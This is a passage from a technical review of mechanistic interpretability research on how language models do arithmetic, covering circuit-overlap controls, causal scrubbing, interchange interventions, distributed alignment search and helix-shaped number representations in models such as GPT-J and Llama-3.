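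Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits look different but do the same thing, which they call "phantom specialization". They attribute this to redundancy in the network. If several routes do the same work, ACDC can remove all but one, and small differences between samples determine which one remains.

In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer groups reached 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common groups reached only 71.7% on rare words. The averages hide this difference, which probably arose because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. A transfer test on sums would have the same problem if larger numbers led to larger circuits.

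The researchers also calculated a transfer efficiency. They started with a core of connections that appeared in the circuits for all five groups, then added further connections from one group's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other groups / gain on the circuit's own group

A value near 1 means that the added connections help every group about equally. Values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where the two gains were 0.733 and 0.756. However, the paper doesn't make it entirely clear which connections were added. It describes them as unique to one group, but the gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the complete circuit. It also reports that unique connections contribute almost nothing once the widely shared ones are in place. If the added connections included some that several groups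 share, high transfer would be less surprising. The accuracies of the complete circuits don't have this problem and support the same conclusion.

Transfer was also high in a related experiment on subject–verb agreement, which used another 75 circuits. Circuits did reliably better on their own group in only one of the five models, by 1.9 percentage points.

### A control with two real rules

Finding no specialisation means little if the method could not have detected it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from earlier in the sequence or ignore the sequence and answer from a memorised table.

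Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads in the last three layers disabled copying but not the table, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the opposite. The researchers therefore knew, before searching for circuits, that the six networks used different components for the two rules.

The search detected the difference in all six cases. Repeated searches for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, while searches for different rules had 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from circuit size alone. Circuits had an accuracy of 0.999 on the rule they were found for and 0.577 on the other rule, where choosing at random between the two rules' answers would give 0.5. Transfer efficiency was slightly negative, at −0.056.

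This control suits the copying experiment, but it is too easy for arithmetic. Its two rules rely on different types of component, one on attention and the other on MLPs. The rules in a bag of heuristics would all receive their operands from the same heads, and many would be in the same MLP block. ACDC, as Bayat Makou and colleagues used it, keeps or removes connections between whole blocks, so it couldn't separate such rules. A circuit for results from 80 to 89 would then also work for results from 40 to 49, because keeping a block would keep all of its rules. The researchers say their claims don't cover specialisation inside a component.

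They demonstrated a milder form of this problem. When they kept every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only the selected ones, the common core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Scoring circuits this way would have hidden how incomplete the core was.

Earlier work on arithmetic interpreted differences between circuits more directly. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* (2024) examined two-operand sums in Gemma-2-2b and concluded that the model uses substantially different computations on closely related subtasks. The paper suggests that this instability may contribute to poor performance on logical reasoning. Given the copying experiment, a claim that the computations differ also requires showing that circuits for different subtasks overlap less than circuits found repeatedly for the same subtask, and that they fail when swapped between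 subtasks.

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Sun (2025) found that the stability of circuits across inputs predicts generalisation but did not test whether unstable circuits also differ in function. The training history of OLMo-2-1B suggests that stability alone is not enough to predict generalisation, although Li and Subramani measured stability differently from Sun.

### The same neurons in symbols, word problems and code

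Naganna and colleagues compared circuits for sums at the level of neurons, but grouped the sums by format. They ranked the neurons in the later layers of three Llama-3 models separately for symbols, Python code and word problems, averaging over 100 correctly answered prompts each time. The shared circuit contains the neurons near the top of all three rankings, which number 784 for addition in Llama-3-8B. The overlap was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined when they included more, so the most important neurons are the most likely to be shared across formats.

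A keep-only test replaced the activations of all neurons outside the shared circuit, from layer 16 onwards, with their averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping a few hundred neurons per layer restored almost the full faithfulness score, while random sets of the same size did worse. A knockout test replaced only the shared neurons' activations, and faithfulness fell quickly. Both tests left the attention heads and all earlier layers intact, so the result concerns only the last part of the calculation from prompt to answer.

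The neurons also seem to respond to similar patterns in each format. Of the shared addition neurons labeled with at least one rule type, 54% had exactly the same set of types in all three formats, compared with about 5% in shuffled data. For subtraction, the figures were 24% and 1%.

These results don't show whether the model uses the same neurons for 47+38 and 26+17, because each ranking is an average over many sums. An ensemble whose rules work in every format would produce the same overlap as a single algorithm. The results are, however, evidence against an ensemble with separate rules for symbols, text and code.

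### Whether the transfer moves a computation or an answer

Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, such as answering 47+38 correctly in code but not in symbols. They ran the model on the failed prompt but set the shared neurons at the last position to their activations from the successful run. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% on multiplication. Doing the same with random neurons corrected almost none.

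They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the transferred activations may contain the answer itself. The patch begins at layer 16 and includes later layers. In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier could read more than half of the answers from the residual stream by layer 19, and it was most accurate at layer 29. Many of the patched neurons may therefore write "85" into the failed run after the successful run has computed it. The patch would then work equally well if the failed run had used a completely different method.

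A donor with different operands would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the failed prompt is 47+38 and the donor is a successful run on 12+31. If the neurons carry the donor's operands or result, the model's answer should move towards 43. If they only signal that the task is addition, it should move towards 85. Naganna and colleagues define such a mismatched condition in their methods but discuss results only for matching donors and random neurons.

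Baeumel and colleagues swapped digits in the same model, but within one format, and their results suggest that the answer would move towards the donor's. If the shared neurons behave like the digit groups in that study, much of the transfer consists of parts of a result.

Even a clear shift towards 43 would not show whether the neurons carried a finished answer or information that later layers still had to combine. Researchers could test this by patching layers 16–18 separately from layers 19 onwards. If the early patch repaired as many failures as the later one, the neurons would be more likely to contribute to the calculation itself. But the boundary is not sharp, because Nikankin and colleagues could already decode answers with high accuracy from layer 16.

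The transfer does show that the later layers can use activations from another format. The model must therefore represent results, or the information that determines them, in compatible ways across symbols, text and code.

### A noise floor and a transfer test for sums

None of these studies compares circuits from different groups of sums at the neuron level with repeated searches on the same group. Such an experiment could proceed as follows:

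1. Choose the unit and the circuit size before looking at the results, and repeat the analysis with neurons and with clusters of neurons that share a period.
2. Extract several circuits for each sum with different partners, and several circuits for each group from separate samples. The overlap among these repetitions is the noise floor.
3. Compare the overlap between groups with this floor. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that gaps as small as theirs require two to five repetitions per group.
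4. Run each circuit alone on its own group and on the others, keeping only the selected neurons in each MLP block. Use circuits of equal size, and include random circuits as a control.
5. Apply the same procedure to networks with a known algorithm and to networks with planted heuristics in a shared MLP.

The choice of groups needs care, because failed transfer isn't always evidence of an ensemble. In the ten-neuron Fourier algorithm, the circuit for sums that end in 5 contains neurons 3 to 7. If only these neurons remain, they give the following last digits:

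| Correct last digit | Active neurons that remain | Digit with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 of 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 of 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 of 5 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 of 5 | none |

The results for 4, 3, 2 and 1 mirror those for 6, 7, 8 and 9. The circuit works on only three of the ten digits, so a transfer test with these groups would wrongly classify a single algorithm as an ensemble.

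Researchers would reduce this risk by including all ten last digits in every group. The circuit for each group should then include all ten neurons, and the calculation of the last digit should transfer. Alternatively, they can keep the original groups but treat the whole period-10 cluster as one unit.

The gradual decline also helps distinguish the Fourier algorithm from an ensemble of separate rules. In the Fourier algorithm, a circuit for sums that end in 5 still gives the right digit for neighbouring sums, whereas a separate rule for results that end in 5 would not help with a sum that ends in 6. This comparison is less useful for the size of the result because range rules can overlap, so a circuit from one range could partly work in the next even in an ensemble.

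## Testing whole hypotheses with causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

Ablations and circuits show which components a model needs for a sum. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablations are less suited to showing what information each component processes. A researcher who thinks a component stores the carry can test this by replacing its activation with the one it had on another sum. The answer should stay the same if the two sums have the same carry and change in a predictable way if they don't.

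Causal scrubbing swaps activations throughout the network at once, but only in ways that should leave the answer unchanged if the hypothesis is correct. Interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the answer.

### How causal scrubbing works

The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by researchers at an AI safety organisation. They write a hypothesis as a graph of intermediate quantities and map each node of this graph to a part of the network. For column addition of two-digit numbers, the graph could have three intermediate nodes:

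- U, the last digit of the result, which is 5 for 47+38
- C, the carry, which is 1
- T, the sum of the tens digits without the carry, which is 7

The answer is then 10·(T + C) + U = 85. The researcher has to say which component corresponds to the carry, but not how its activations represent 0 and 1. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a reference sum, such as 47+38.
2. For each node, draw a random sum that has the same value there. For example, 12+63 also has U = 5, 16+27 also has C = 1, and 31+40 also has T = 7.
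3. Give each component its activation from the sum drawn for it. If the graph has nodes further back, repeat the drawing for them. The carry in 16+27 depends on the last digits 6 and 7, so the 6 could come from 86+11 and the 7 from 50+37.
4. Give every part of the network that the hypothesis leaves out its activation from a random sum.
5. Run the rest of the network, record the loss, and average over many reference sums.

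In this example, the network receives activations from sums with the answers 75, 43 and 71, and should still answer 85. Step 4 prevents an idle component from being mistaken for the carry. If the carry is actually represented elsewhere in the network, that representation takes random values and the model gets many sums wrong.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* explains why the method uses activations from other inputs instead of zeros or averages. Suppose a model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero would barely affect the output, so M2 would look unimportant. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input would not trigger the fallback to M3, so the model would use the wrong information from M2 and perform worse.

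The score compares three losses:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact network, and L_shuffled is the loss when researchers randomly reassign the correct answers among the model's outputs. If these are 0.1 and 5.1, and scrubbing gives a loss of 1.1, the hypothesis recovers (5.1 − 1.1) / (5.1 − 0.1) = 80%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and according to the appendix, it should be used to compare hypotheses, not as a literal fraction of the behaviour explained.

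### Brackets and induction

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They thought that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, while a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The hypothesis scored 88% with added details about where the first two heads get their information, 84% with added details about the third head instead, and 72% with both. In the full test, a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs.

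These scores are less impressive than they look because the intact model's loss was only 0.0003. If shuffling gave a loss of 1, for example, a score of 72% would mean a scrubbed loss of 0.28, more than 900 times the original. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is subtly wrong in several ways.

Their other test concerned induction in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. A simple hypothesis is that a second-layer head looks for a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and predicts that token again. This recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive more information from the first layer. They also treated separately three first-layer heads that attend to repetitions of the current token. These changes raised the recovered loss to 86%. The detailed write-up, *causal scrubbing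 results on induction heads*, adds that the resulting hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

An explanation can therefore identify the right heads and still miss most of how they work. In a later review below the original post, one of the method's developers calls such negative results the work's main contribution and says they led the team to abandon interpretability research. The developer also suggests that few researchers adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

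### Swapping the carry in 47+38

Suppose a researcher thinks a particular component stores the carry. While the model computes 47+38, the researcher replaces that component's activation with the one from 26+59. Both sums carry a 1, so the answer should remain 85. The researcher then uses the activation from 21+34, which has no carry. The tens digit should now be 4+3+0 = 7, so the model should answer 75.

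The choice of donors matters more than it might seem. 26+59 also makes 85, so the first swap would succeed even if the component stored the complete result. 21+34 ends in 5, like 85, so the second swap can't reveal whether the component also stores the last digit. Two other donors separate these possibilities:

| Donor | Answer if the component stores only the carry | ... the carry and the last digit | ... the complete result |
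|---|---|---|---|
| 26+59 = 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 16+27 = 43 | 85 | 83 | 43 |
| 21+34 = 55 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| 21+32 = 53 | 75 | 73 | 53 |

Baeumel and colleagues found that the neurons for the last digit in Llama-3-8B pass on that digit but not its carry. To run this test on that model, a researcher would first have to find the carry elsewhere, if the model computes one at all.

### The ensemble as a rival graph

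An ensemble of heuristics can also be a graph. It has one node r_j for each rule, which is 1 if the sum satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

score(c) = r_1·v_1(c) + r_2·v_2(c) + … + r_n·v_n(c)

where v_j(c) is the support that rule j gives to c. Under this hypothesis, a neuron can take its activation from any sum on which its rule has the same value.

Suppose that two researchers disagree about one component. One thinks it stores the carry, and the other thinks it is the rule for results from 80 to 89 in the three-rule ensemble that gave 85 three votes. They would expect different results from the same swaps into 47+38:

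| Donor | If the component stores the carry | If it is the rule for 80–89 |
|---|---|---|
| 16+27 = 43 | 85 stays | 85 loses a vote and ties with 45 and 65 |
| 31+52 = 83 | 85 becomes 75 | 85 stays |

The carry hypothesis permits the swap from 16+27 but not the one from 31+52, and the rule hypothesis does the reverse. To test both with causal scrubbing, the researchers would scrub the network twice, each time making only the swaps that one hypothesis permits, and compare the losses.

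Scrubbing can also detect a mistake that average accuracy after a removal would miss. Suppose researchers mistake the ten-neuron Fourier algorithm for ten separate rules, each either on or off, and scrub the neurons accordingly. For a sum that ends in 5, neuron 5 keeps its activation of 1 because its donors must also end in 5. Every other neuron takes its activation from a random sum on which its rule is supposedly off. But each neuron is also partly active for neighbouring digits, at 0.81 for two and 0.31 for two more, so the activations it receives from these donors average 0.25.

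As a result, the correct digit's lead over each of its neighbours falls from 0.48 to an average of 0.14. If the donors are independent and all last digits are equally common, this lead varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the model would often choose a wrong digit. Ten genuine on/off rules would pass the test without any loss. The Fourier neurons would also pass if the researchers treated them as one unit whose value is the last digit. The rule hypothesis could pass if it specified how active each neuron is for every digit, but that would amount to describing the Fourier calculation neuron by neuron.

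### Interchange interventions and learned subspaces

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a predicted result. Researchers run the model on one input, the base, and replace an activation with the one from another input, the source. They then make the corresponding change in the hypothesised algorithm, and its output is the prediction. For the carry swap from 21+34, for example, the prediction is 75. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory, in which an algorithm explains a network if it faithfully simplifies what happens inside it.

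The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer / all pairs tested

A component that has no influence on the answer can still get a moderately high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Among all combinations of two last digits, 45% produce a carry. Two random sums therefore have the same carry with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and swapping the carry between them should leave the answer unchanged. If the network adds perfectly, a component with no influence would thus score about 50% when tested as the carry. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for pairs on which the answer should change.

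They also need to know which part of the network to swap. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of the early methods, because researchers who test the wrong correspondence between variables and components may miss a structure that the network really has. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the location instead. It looks for directions in a layer's activations, which can each involve many neurons. If R is a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activation is

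h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_source − R·h_base)

The part of the activation along these k directions comes from the source, and the rest comes from the base. For example, suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1) on the base and (5, 7) on the source, and the learned direction is the one in which both increase equally. The swap gives (7, 5), which has the source's sum, 12, and the base's difference, 2. Swapping individual neurons could not produce this result.

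DAS starts with arbitrary directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher still has to supply the algorithm, so a search for a carry can't show that the model uses something else. Because DAS optimises the directions to make the swaps succeed, only its accuracy on held-out pairs counts as evidence.

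### How a wrong explanation can pass

Causal scrubbing depends only on which inputs a hypothesis treats as equivalent at each node. Two hypotheses that group the inputs the same way lead to the same swaps and the same score. For example, a network could determine the carry by checking whether the last digits add up to at least 10. Or it could find the last digit of the result, then check whether it is smaller than the last digit of the first operand, as 5 is smaller than 7 in 47 + 38 = 85. The two methods always agree, so a graph with a single carry node can't distinguish them. A more detailed graph can, if the methods use different intermediate quantities and the researchers map these to parts of the network.

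The same problem arises when two quantities coincide only in the test data. If the second operand always ends in 9, the ones digits produce a carry exactly when the first operand does not end in 0. Researchers could then mistake a component that detects multiples of 10 for one that computes the carry, but testing more varied sums would reveal the error.

Averaging can also hide a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 0.5 on each of two sums, and scrubbing under a wrong hypothesis raises one loss to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This cancellation requires a model whose loss has room to fall. Llama-3-8B has much less room than Pythia-6.9B, which gets most additions wrong.

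Comparing the losses sum by sum solves this problem. The appendix's argument for using the average is that comparing every output would also require researchers to explain random noise in the model's behaviour. That is a good reason if the goal is to explain why a model performs well overall, but it is less convincing for arithmetic, where the pattern of individual failures is one of the main differences between an algorithm and an ensemble of shortcuts.

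Independent draws can also make an ensemble hypothesis look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute an error of 0.1 in a random direction. If the errors always point the same way on a given addition problem, they add up to 10. If scrubbing takes each neuron's activation from a different problem, the errors partly cancel and typically total only about 1. Redwood Research acknowledges that a hypothesis can appear more accurate because it ignores such correlations. An ensemble graph with hundreds of separate rules would be especially vulnerable to this problem.

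Redwood Research also describes a model that uses a shortcut that isn't always valid and has other components that suppress the shortcut. If the shortcut works on every test input, the suppressing components only hurt performance on those inputs. A hypothesis that omits them can then recover the whole loss despite being incomplete. The researchers propose letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes its score most, which should expose an important omission.

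Vague hypotheses pass easily because they allow few swaps. If the whole network is a single node that computes the sum, scrubbing changes nothing and the score is 100%. The bracket hypothesis lost accuracy as it became more detailed. The developers say they prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but do not offer a way to measure specificity. A score of 90% for an ensemble and 80% for an algorithm would therefore favour the ensemble only if the two graphs were similarly specific. One way to check this would be to report how many donors each node allows. A carry node accepts about half of all sums as donors, while a node for the exact result accepts only sums with the same answer.

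### Several explanations of one network

Even perfect scores may not single out an explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One network computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can do this with simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that not both are, or it can check separately for each of the two cases in which only one is true.

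The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. When they started from circuits instead, they found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. The repeated searches on the copying task also showed that different circuits can do the same thing, but here the interpretations involved different algorithms as well.

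Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four operations.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four inputs, which give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Addition of numbers from 0 to 300 has more than 8 billion such pairs, so a wrong algorithm has far more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large language models, but argue that anyone who believes they don't apply needs to show why the problem disappears. They found 3,209 valid circuits even for the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten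 zeros from ones.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. This doesn't help much in choosing between an algorithm and an ensemble, because two explanations that agree on every tested sum may disagree about new ones. They also discuss stricter proposals, which are more useful for this choice. An explanation could be required to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. It could also be required to pass several different kinds of test.

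### When the map does the calculation

DAS uses straight directions, so it could miss a quantity that a network stores in a more complicated way. A more flexible map could find it, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The set of inputs must be countable, different inputs must lead to different activations in every layer, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The network also needs enough neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.

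The reason is easiest to see with the carry. If the activations at a layer still differ for every pair of addends, a flexible enough map can recover 47 and 38 from them. It can then add these numbers using the source's carry of 0, get 75, and return an activation that makes the network output that answer. The swap succeeds perfectly because the map has done the addition.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this is possible in practice, using the two-name task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which fail at the task. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and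 their IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues call such a map an extreme form of overfitting and note that it may be impossible to learn from limited data or may fail on new inputs. Some of their own searches failed. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, an algorithm that first copies one input reached only about 50% with every type of map, probably because the non-linear map was not powerful enough. But their successful maps also worked on held-out examples, so testing on held-out data is not enough to guard against this kind of overfitting.

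Restricting the search to linear maps makes the test informative again, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. That assumption is reasonable for a number represented on a circle, whose two coordinates lie in a plane, and a search for the subspaces that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add numbers needs a similar assumption. A practical safeguard is to repeat the search on the same network with random weights. If the supposed carry is just as easy to find there, finding it in the trained model is not evidence that the model computes it.

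### Letting different inputs follow different algorithms

An IIA of 70% could mean that an algorithm describes the network approximately on all inputs, or perfectly on some and not at all on others. To distinguish these cases, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap worked. It treated 1,000 examples of a language task as points, connected two points if the swaps between them worked in both directions, and searched for groups in which every point was connected to every other.

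Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider this too rigid, since a single failed swap excludes an input. Instead, they divide the inputs among several algorithms and require only a minimum IIA within each group. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Seven simple models described what a layer might contain:

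- one of the numbers, X, Y or Z
- the sum of two of them, X+Y, Y+Z or X+Z
- the complete sum

For each model, they used DAS to search each of the 12 layers for the corresponding quantity, with subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. In one example, the base is 4+2+8 and the source is 3+9+7. If the layer contains X+Y, replacing the base's subtotal with the source's should give 12+8 = 20. (The paper gives 19 because it adds 3+9 as 11.) A subspace with no effect on the answer would match the X+Y model on only 6.7% of pairs, so the baseline is much lower than for a carry.

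The separate numbers could be found with high accuracy up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the complete sum remained. Between those layers, all the informative models were partly right. X+Y fitted better than the other two subtotals, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y. The model for the complete sum fitted perfectly in every layer, but it is trivial because it describes only the final answer, not the steps that lead to it.

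Pîslar and colleagues then examined layer 7. They tested the swaps between all 499,500 pairs of inputs in both directions and assigned inputs to the models with a greedy procedure. It finds the model that covers the most inputs at a chosen IIA, keeps those inputs, and repeats the search on the rest. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that do not end up there:

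strength = 1 − inputs assigned to the trivial model / all inputs

At required accuracies from 90% to 100%, combinations such as Y with X+Y covered more inputs than either model alone, and combining all the models covered the most. At 80%, the single and combined models performed equally well. In a second experiment, on 64 logical expressions, individual models covered at most half with perfect accuracy, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%.

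These results are weaker evidence for a mixture than they appear. The procedure starts with the best single model and then adds inputs that the others cover, so a combination can hardly cover less than its best member. It also assigns inputs to groups after seeing which swaps succeed, and swaps between different groups don't count towards the score. It would be more convincing to predict the groups in advance, for example by the size of X, or to check them with subspaces from a separate training run.

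The mixture also differs from what an ensemble of heuristics would produce, because in a combined model every input follows exactly one algorithm, whereas in an ensemble several rules contribute to the same answer. Pîslar and colleagues interpret the middle layers as a gradual transition between stages of a calculation. GPT-2 might add X and Y first on every input but finish this step earlier for some inputs than for others. Layer 7 would then look like a mixture even though the model used a single algorithm.

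### Scrubbing the bag of heuristics

The main published evidence for a bag of heuristics in pretrained models does not include causal scrubbing, though someone may have run such a test. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons by rule, and Naganna and colleagues transferred the activations of groups of neurons between formats. Neither tests a complete graph in which every neuron takes its activation from a different, supposedly equivalent sum. A comment below Redwood Research's post reports that the known single-algorithm explanations of small modular-addition networks held up quite well under scrubbing, but it gives no scores.

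Testing the ensemble account of Llama-3-8B with causal scrubbing would require a node for each of the 3,200 most important neurons. On 47+38, the test would replace the activation of a neuron labelled "result in 80–89" with its activation on another sum in this range. If a neuron's rule does not apply to 47+38, the replacement would come from another sum on which the neuron should also be inactive. The unlabelled 9% and the remaining neurons in those layers would receive activations from random sums.

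The existing labels would probably score poorly because their threshold is so loose that many swaps would replace a high activation with a low one or the reverse. A poor score could therefore mean that the labels are imprecise, not that the model lacks heuristics. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by dividing each neuron's activation into several levels and fitting the rules on one set of sums before scrubbing on another. They would also need to scrub a competing graph with clusters of neurons that share a period, because the same loss could be good for one hypothesis and poor for the other, depending on how many swaps each allows.

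## Changing the number a model represents and checking the answer

Interchange interventions copy an activation from another run. If researchers have a formula for how a model represents numbers, they can also write in a number they choose. For example, they could run a model on 47+38, overwrite its representation of 47 with the formula's vector for 52, and check whether it answers 90.

If a single algorithm reads its operands from this representation, the edit should work for every number and in every task that uses the algorithm. With an ensemble, the edit might work only partly, because only the rules that read the edited features would use the new number. But an ensemble would also pass if all its rules read the same representation, so editing an operand mainly tests how the model stores numbers.

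Editing the sum is more informative. A single algorithm should at some point represent the sum, or parts of it such as the last digit, in the same form whichever operands produced it. Everything the model computes after the edit should then match the edited value.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes a formula for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two researchers behind it gave GPT-J a range of whole numbers and found that its activations after the first layer repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the activations also contain a component that grows almost linearly. The researchers combined the line with four circles:

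h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

h(a) is the activation for the number a, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. As a increases, the point moves around each circle and forward along the line, tracing a generalised helix. The data did not fully determine the periods. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, and the period of 2 disappeared from the analysis when they used 361 numbers instead of 360.

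Representing numbers only as positions on a line would be simpler, but the positions would have to be extremely precise for addition to work. A line fitted to a reduced version of GPT-J's number representations explained 99.7% of the variance, yet adding positions on it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

To test the helix, they ran the model on one sum, a′+b, and replaced its activation for a′ with the formula's vector for a. They then measured how much the logit of a+b rose. For comparison, they inserted the complete original activation for a, a version reduced to the nine directions in which activations vary most, and a polynomial fit with nine terms. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, including five other tasks:

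| Task | Complete activation | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix preserved 86% of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the same numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit just any data. Removing only the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But the helix did worse than the nine main directions on three of the six tasks, including the simple equation x − a = 0. GPT-J's representation of a number therefore contains information that the formula leaves out.

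This is good evidence about the representation but reveals little about the mechanism. A rule for numbers ending in 7 could read the period-10 circle, and a rule for numbers above 40 could read the line. If the helix were edited, both rules would respond to the new number.

The paper's stronger claim is that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm, which small networks use for modular addition. In GPT-J, the proposed steps are:

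1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 use them to build a helix for a+b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27 read this new helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The best evidence is for the helix that represents the sum. At some layers, replacing the model's activation at the last position with a nine-term helix for a+b worked better than replacing it with its 27 main directions of variation. The researchers also described the inputs of the most important neurons as waves in a, b and a+b, and replacing the real inputs with these waves preserved about 75% of the performance. However, they could not isolate the multiplication that would combine two helices into a third, so the decisive part of step 3 remains a hypothesis.

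The fit for the sum was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, even though Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate at addition. It got 98.0% of sums of numbers below 100 right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B. The researchers suspect that Llama-3.1-8B uses additional methods, perhaps because each of its MLP neurons multiplies two quantities, and they accept that the Clock could be one method in an ensemble.

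### Adding months in base 10

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents months on a circle with a period of 12, so it could rotate August by six places, or it could add 8 and 6 to get 14 and convert that to February. They compared questions about months, weekdays and hours with ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

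The model's accuracy already suggests that it does not answer the month questions by rotating around a circle. Rotation would work the same way for four months after January and four months after November. But the model was always right when the sum was at most 12, and its accuracy fell to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and to 31% for larger sums.

To find where the model adds, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations that can be swapped with a predicted effect. They searched separately for the starting point (such as August), the offset (such as six) and the result. At the last position, the accuracy of swaps around the MLP in layer 18 was:

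| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After this MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, so the model apparently combines the two inputs there. At the last position, the circle of months was not reliably detectable until layers 22–25, too late for the model to have used it in this step. The evidence is less clear for ordinary addition, where the researchers could not separate the two operands well even before the MLP.

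They then moved activations between tasks. When they inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the question was. On the months task, the transferred sums led to the right month about as often as the model's own calculations did. On each of the three calendar and clock tasks, the best accuracy was at least 40%.

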